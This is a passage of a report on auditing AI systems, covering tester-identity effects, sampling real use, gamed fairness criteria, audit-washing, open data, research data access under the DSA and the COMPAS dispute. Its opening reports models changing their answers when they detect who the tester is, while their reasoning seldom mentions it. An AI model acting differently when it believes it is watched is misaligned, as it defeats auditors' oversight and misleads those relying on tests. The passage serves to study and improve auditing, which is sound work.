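Most of these differences are too small to turn a clear pass into a failure. They concern what models report about themselves and how they grade answers, and the study did not measure how well the models carried out critical tasks. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that had not, mostly ones with more objective questions. The results therefore do not suggest that every audit is distorted, but they do show that a model can respond to a tester's identity without being instructed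 to. The researchers worry that more harmful behaviour could depend on the user in the same way.

An auditor can look for the effect by running identical tasks under their own identity and several ordinary ones, then reporting any difference. This works only for clues the auditor thinks to vary. The effect also differs between models, so a check that works on one may miss it in another. For example, Askell had the largest overall effect on Claude but ranked 45th for GLM-5.2, a model from another developer.

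A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for checking whether the user's identity affected its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of the reasoning records that the researchers examined, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their answers still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. An auditor therefore can't rule out the tester's influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention the tester.

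### Samples of real use

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that nobody can trust test environments alone, and that auditors must "find a way to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, objected that random samples of real conversations don't let anyone anticipate new problems.

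Good evidence supports Chiodo's concern that tests differ from real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, so it is weak evidence of how well the test prompts represent real attacks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when users ask. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who used a single, neatly worded question could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which model was more honest.

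Steinhardt is right that observing real use can't show how a model would act in a situation that hasn't happened yet. Nobody should wait for a real user to ask for help with a biological weapon to find out how the model responds. A sample of real use also has the same statistical limits as a test, and any harm found in it has already happened to someone.

The two methods therefore provide different evidence, and an auditor of an important system needs both. Samples of real use can show whether test results hold in practice, while tests can cover dangers that have not yet appeared. If a model is much more careful in tests than in similar real conversations, the auditor has reason to distrust the tests. But the difference may also come from the tasks, because no two sets of conversations are alike.

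Sampling real use is already practical on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude through a privacy-preserving tool. If an error-free search of that many independent conversations found no case of some behaviour, the behaviour's rate would be below about 12 in a million. However, according to Anthropic's report on the pilot, the data stayed on the company's servers and no outside researcher saw a raw conversation. The researchers could publish inconvenient findings, but they could not check what the tool had missed. Letting an auditor read a small random sample under strict confidentiality would help to catch such omissions.

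### Meeting the criterion and missing the goal

The welfare office's ranking system wrongly selected 4% of honest foreign nationals and 2% of honest citizens, a ratio of 2, which broke the council's limit of 1.25. The vendor could get the system to pass by making it worse for citizens. If it wrongly selected 3.2% of honest citizens, the ratio would be exactly 1.25. Another 432 honest citizens would be under investigation, and no foreign national would be better off. A second limit, on the rate for each group, would prevent this.

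A criterion can also leave out the people who act on the model's scores. Suppose the vendor retrains the model properly, and it now wrongly selects 2% of each group, or 720 citizens and 240 foreign nationals. Investigators can drop a case if they think the model has made a mistake. They drop half of the citizens' cases but only a tenth of the foreign nationals', perhaps because foreign documents are harder to check. They therefore investigate 360 honest citizens (1%) and 216 honest foreign nationals (1.8%). The model passes with a ratio of 1, but the office as a whole exceeds the limit with a ratio of 1.8. Human review could also correct an unfair model, so an audit of the model alone may make the office look fairer or less fair than it is.

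An audit of the whole system in use would catch this. The office could also give its investigators the same cases but show the scores to only a random half of them. Comparing the two groups' decisions would show how the tool changes human judgement, which no test of the model can show. Such a trial takes months and needs many cases, so it makes most sense for systems that affect large numbers of people.

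Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a quick measure, such as a blood test result, in place of a slower outcome, such as survival. Kaur notes that they accept the substitute only if it predicts the real outcome in the patients concerned. The welfare office could likewise check every few years whether a better ratio goes with fewer missed rent payments among honest claimants. If it doesn't, the council needs a different criterion.

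### Harms spread over many systems

An audit of a single AI system will miss harms that arise from many systems together. Suppose five landlords each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good tenants. If the five programs make unrelated mistakes, only about one in 100,000 good tenants who apply to all five will be turned down everywhere. If all five landlords use the same model and data, the same 10% will be turned down everywhere, or 10,000 in 100,000. Each landlord's audit would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

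Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) say in *AI auditing* that audits are unsuitable for some of AI's effects on society. Diakopoulos adds that some effects become visible only over a long period. The best response to such harms is to study people instead of products. A housing regulator could follow a random sample of tenants through all their applications, and require landlords to name the model they use, to see how many decisions depend on the same model. This would be slow, and it might be hard to say which landlord should fix the problem, but the regulator could at least discover that some people can't rent anywhere.

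### What is easy to audit

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has argued since the 1990s that the demand for audits changes the organisations they are meant to check. Organisations must make their work auditable, so they turn it into things an auditor can count and document. According to LSE, Power found that value-for-money audits, which were supposed to focus attention on outcomes and effective policy, tended to shift effort towards measurable outputs and cost efficiency. The same pressure contributed to a culture of box-ticking. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) answers critics with a model of how keeping an audit trail can itself shape an organisation.

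Power's argument fits AI audits well. Anyone with the right data can calculate a ratio of selection rates, but judging whether the office should rank claimants at all, or whether it treats them with respect, is much harder. If managers' careers depend on the ratio, they will probably spend more on improving it than on answering claimants' calls. However, Power's evidence comes from older kinds of audit, and there is no comparable study of organisations before and after AI audits.

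The measurable criteria are still needed, because without them the council would have no way to notice that foreign nationals were twice as likely to be wrongly selected. But the audit should also include evidence that is hard to count. The auditor could interview a random sample of claimants, including people the office has cleared, and list the parts of the council's goal that no criterion covers.

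### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak audit to make a harmful or unlawful practice look acceptable. Goodman and Trehu (2022) raised this concern about audits of algorithms in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*. According to a summary by HCLTech, an information technology company, they warn that a badly designed audit is at best meaningless and at worst deflects attention from the harm or even excuses it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, make a similar criticism of companies that audit themselves. They consider outside audits better only if the standards are credible, and they don't think the industry can write credible standards for itself.

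According to The Living Library's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu conclude that auditing could be a robust way to hold AI systems accountable, but that present arrangements are not yet good enough.

Kaur gives the best reason to keep even narrow tests. A clean result on 520 independent prompts shows with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate on such prompts is below about 1 in 174, although it is no evidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. That is useful to a buyer, and it is misleading only when the developer reports only that testers "found no harmful outputs". In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

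A full statement of scope in an appendix will not prevent audit-washing if the company announces only that the system passed. Lawmakers could require anyone who advertises a passed audit to state its limits in the same place. For the letter-reading model, two sentences would be enough: "Version 3 made no serious errors on 1,000 letters in May, so its rate of serious errors on similar letters is probably below 0.3% overall and below 6% for letters in foreign languages. The auditor did not examine later versions or what staff do with the results."

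## What does open data add to assessments and audits?

Open data lets outsiders repeat a check, correct it or ask a question the auditor never asked. People use the term for four things: documentation of models and datasets, public registers of systems in use, published assessments and audits, and outside researchers' access to an organisation's data. The table shows what each could add at the invented welfare office.

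| Kind of open data | What the public or researchers get | What they can check | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The vendor's description of the model and its training data | Whether the data suit the task | Whether the description is true |
| Public register | An entry saying that the office ranks claims | That the system exists, and who runs it | How it treats claimants |
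| Published assessments and audits | The auditor's report, with selection rates for each group | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Cases the auditor left out |
| Researcher access | Individual claim records, under strict conditions | New questions, such as where delays are longest | Anything the office did not record or supply |

### What developers publish about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists 100 kinds of information and gives developers of general-purpose models one point for each kind they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell sharply in the index's third edition.

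| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Scores fell from 2024 to 2025, but the two years are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and scored a different set of companies. In 2024, every company also prepared its own report for the index. In 2025, the researchers had to gather information on six companies themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher. Mistral was one of the six, and its score fell by 37 points.

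Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the energy use and emissions of its model training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, although the company was not one of the six, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or questions the model had already seen. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone test it but doesn't disclose what data it was trained on. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released models for anyone to download, but they averaged only 30 points.

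The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the official template a "common minimal baseline". Developers must post the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. As with the Act's energy documentation, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

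The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* says the Commission will not audit the data's content, though it can act on complaints. A false summary could therefore go unnoticed unless an outsider has evidence against it, as when a publisher finds its articles in a model's answers. There seems to be no public count of how many developers have published a summary.

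### Registers of systems in use

The United Kingdom requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool covered by its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish records for every such tool that departments had identified by March of that year. It met this target, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI site that counts 125 records. A later, unofficial count by Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* found 136 from 73 public bodies.

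Neither number shows how complete the register is. The target covered only tools that departments had identified, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. If a department overlooked a tool, the government could meet the target without publishing a record of it. An independent reviewer could compare the register with government software contracts, which would at least reveal purchased tools that lack a record.

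Since February 2025, Australia has required agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, researchers found that many were uninformative or hard to locate (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). A central register at least avoids the problem of locating documents, which also affects New York's hiring audits.

### Published assessments and audits

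Large platforms publish their risk assessments and audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, so readers can compare them with other evidence. For example, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X's assessment treated sexual deepfakes mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere. At the time, X was under investigation over images made with its own chatbot, Grok.

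A published number can still be hard to interpret. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos it missed, readers can't tell whether it labelled most of them or a small fraction.

The documents are also long and legalistic, so Scott and Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library that people can query through an AI assistant. It cites the page for each passage, so answers are easy to check. But it searches for exact words and may misread tables, so a failed search does not prove that a company left something out.

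### Data access for researchers

Platforms used to give researchers much of their data voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act partly replaces this voluntary access with a legal right to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children.

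Article 40 sets up two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Bruns, a media researcher, reports that X rejected about three quarters of such requests, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, such as recommendation histories and internal documents. A national regulator must vet researchers before they can access it. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the Irish regulator's conditions. This regulator handles most large platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that they need it. They must also study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of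 charge.

Researchers have been able to apply for data access since October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had obtained access yet. Regulators had still approved no applications in September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

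Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had requested the data, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken an application for an approval.

The process is demanding. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first rejections, of their request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and learned almost four months later that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not even proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and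 security staff from the start.

This right will soon cover an AI product directly. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the resulting duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is still unclear how far these duties extend to conversations in which the chatbot does not search the web.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example of outsiders using open data concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The American newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White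 defendants as medium or high risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis and preferred a different measure, the share of defendants with a medium or high rating who went on to reoffend. ProPublica's own figures for this were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so such a rating meant roughly the same for both groups.

ProPublica had published its data and code, so other people could examine both arguments. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study, takes students through the main file of 7,214 defendants and 53 columns. Three years after the original story, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake. ProPublica had required two years of follow-up for people who did not reoffend, but had not applied the same cut-off to those who did. The file therefore contained too many reoffenders, and correcting this lowered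 the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%.

The correction affected Northpointe's measure, the share of flagged people who reoffend, much more than ProPublica's, the share of non-reoffenders whom the software flags. Only Northpointe's measure depends on how many reoffenders are in the file, because ProPublica's is calculated from non-reoffenders alone.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used public data to work out parts of the secret COMPAS formula. Their results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about it and suggested that officials may often calculate scores from wrong information. This last finding was unrelated to either side's fairness measure, but it could matter a great deal to a defendant whose score is wrong because of a typing error.

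### Why the two measures conflict

Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, but 20 of 100 in group B. These shares are the groups' base rates. A tool has equal error rates if it misses the same share of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags the same share of people who won't reoffend. It has equal predictive value if the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

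| | Group A | Group B, with equal error rates | Group B, with equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% | 80% |

When the tool has equal error rates in both groups, a flag is right 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B, because group B has more non-reoffenders who can be wrongly flagged. A stricter threshold for group B can raise that 50% to 80%, but compared with group A, the tool then misses twice the share of reoffenders and wrongly flags far fewer non-reoffenders.

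No cleverer threshold can avoid the conflict. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then, in a group of *N* people:

- The tool correctly flags *N* × *b* × *c* people.
- These are a share *v* of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags *N* × *b* × *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.
- Dividing by the *N* × (1 − *b*) people who do not reoffend gives the rate of wrong flags: *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

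If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the rates of wrong flags must differ too. If the tool catches any reoffenders, the only exception is *v* = 1, when it flags no one wrongly. Even then, a low-risk rating would be less reliable in the group with a higher share of reoffenders, unless the tool also caught every reoffender. Both measures can therefore hold for both high and low ratings only if the tool predicts perfectly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in one of many studies prompted by the COMPAS dispute.

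The data could not settle which measure is right, because a defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about the chance of a wrong flag, while a judge needs the score to mean the same thing for every defendant. The base rates are also disputable, since the data record arrests rather than offences. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing.

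The welfare council's limit of 1.25 applies to error rates. If the ranking system exceeded it, the vendor could argue, much as Northpointe did, that a selected claim is equally likely to contain an error whatever the claimant's nationality. The council should choose between these two measures when it sets its criteria, and explain its choice.

### Reasons to withhold data

ProPublica's release also shows how open data can harm privacy. According to ProPublica, its database holds criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and risk scores for individual defendants. The defendants can't take the files back from everyone who has downloaded them. Removing names would help, but a neighbour might still recognise someone from their age, race and arrest dates.

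Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, according to the article *Machine Bias*. Outsiders could measure the results without the formula, but a defendant could not check whether the company had calculated a particular score correctly. A court could let the defendant's expert see the calculation without disclosing it to Northpointe's competitors.

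Publishing some details would also help people cheat or attack a system. If the office published the exact signs of fraud its model looks for, dishonest claimants could avoid them. That is a good reason to withhold the signs, but not the error rates. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out steps for handling sensitive information, so that departments can withhold some details and publish the rest.

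Selective release is hard to detect because everything an organisation publishes may be accurate. A vendor that tests a model on ten groups can publish only the six good results. Fixed reporting templates make such omissions easier to spot, because missing results leave empty fields. They work best if the organisation must explain each gap.

Even complete data achieve little if nobody uses them. It took three years for anyone to publicly report the mistake in ProPublica's file, one of the most studied datasets in the field. Few people will spend months on a small agency's records. Public funding for reanalysis, or a rule that the regulator checks a sample of published files, would do more to improve scrutiny of such agencies than publishing more data.

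### Between secrecy and full publication

A secure research environment is a computer system in which researchers can analyse sensitive data but can't take the raw records away. It is often combined with vetted access, which limits who may see the data. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, says platforms may have to provide Article 40 data through such an environment or through a direct software connection. Anyone may download machine-readable audit files, which contain results in a standard format that software can read.

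| Route | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | Linking sensitive records about individuals | The holder may control what goes in, and other teams can't easily repeat the work |
| Vetted access | Non-public data that could reveal serious risks | Slow, and too costly for most small groups |
| Machine-readable audit files | Comparing results across many systems and years | Only the questions the format allows for |

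Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that a contract for Article 40 data would stop them from sharing it outside their team. Reviewers could not rerun the analysis, so a mistake like ProPublica's might never be found. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting a second vetted team run the same code on the same data. Platforms must also publish catalogues so that applicants know what data exist before requesting them, but Weller finds the catalogues superficial so far.

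Audit files would be much cheaper. For each group, a file could give the number of people the system assessed, the number it selected and the number with missing information, along with the model version, the dates and the auditor's criteria. Anyone could then recalculate a reported ratio and compare it with the previous year's. Publishers would need to protect people in very small groups, for example by combining several years of data. Tech Policy Press's library and Tesseract Academy's collection of British records show demand for such files, since volunteers and companies had to assemble documents that governments could have required in one format from the start.

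The sensible approach for the welfare office would be to publish the register entry and audit file for everyone and restrict the claim records to vetted researchers, because most people who want to know whether the office is breaking its own limit would not need those records.

### Does publication change behaviour?

There is good evidence that public scoring can change what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the index's indicators, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. The first edition had already ranked them publicly, but they had also been asked directly for reports, so the effect of the ranking alone is unclear. The change also may not last, since scores were lower a year later. In 2025, the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored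 in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

There is less evidence that publication changes the systems themselves. The *Gender Shades* audit and studies of emissions disclosure suggest that it can. But Scott and Jahangir found that Pornhub has again refused to check the age of all its visitors, although its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. A company can choose to accept a bad public report if making the change would hurt it more than the embarrassment.

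In March 2026 the British government studied how well its algorithm records increase public understanding and trust, but the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* does not give the results. Trust is also the wrong measure of success for a record that reveals a bad system. Because the government published its records over several years, researchers could compare tools whose records came out early with similar tools whose records came out later, and see whether departments changed or dropped more of the early ones.
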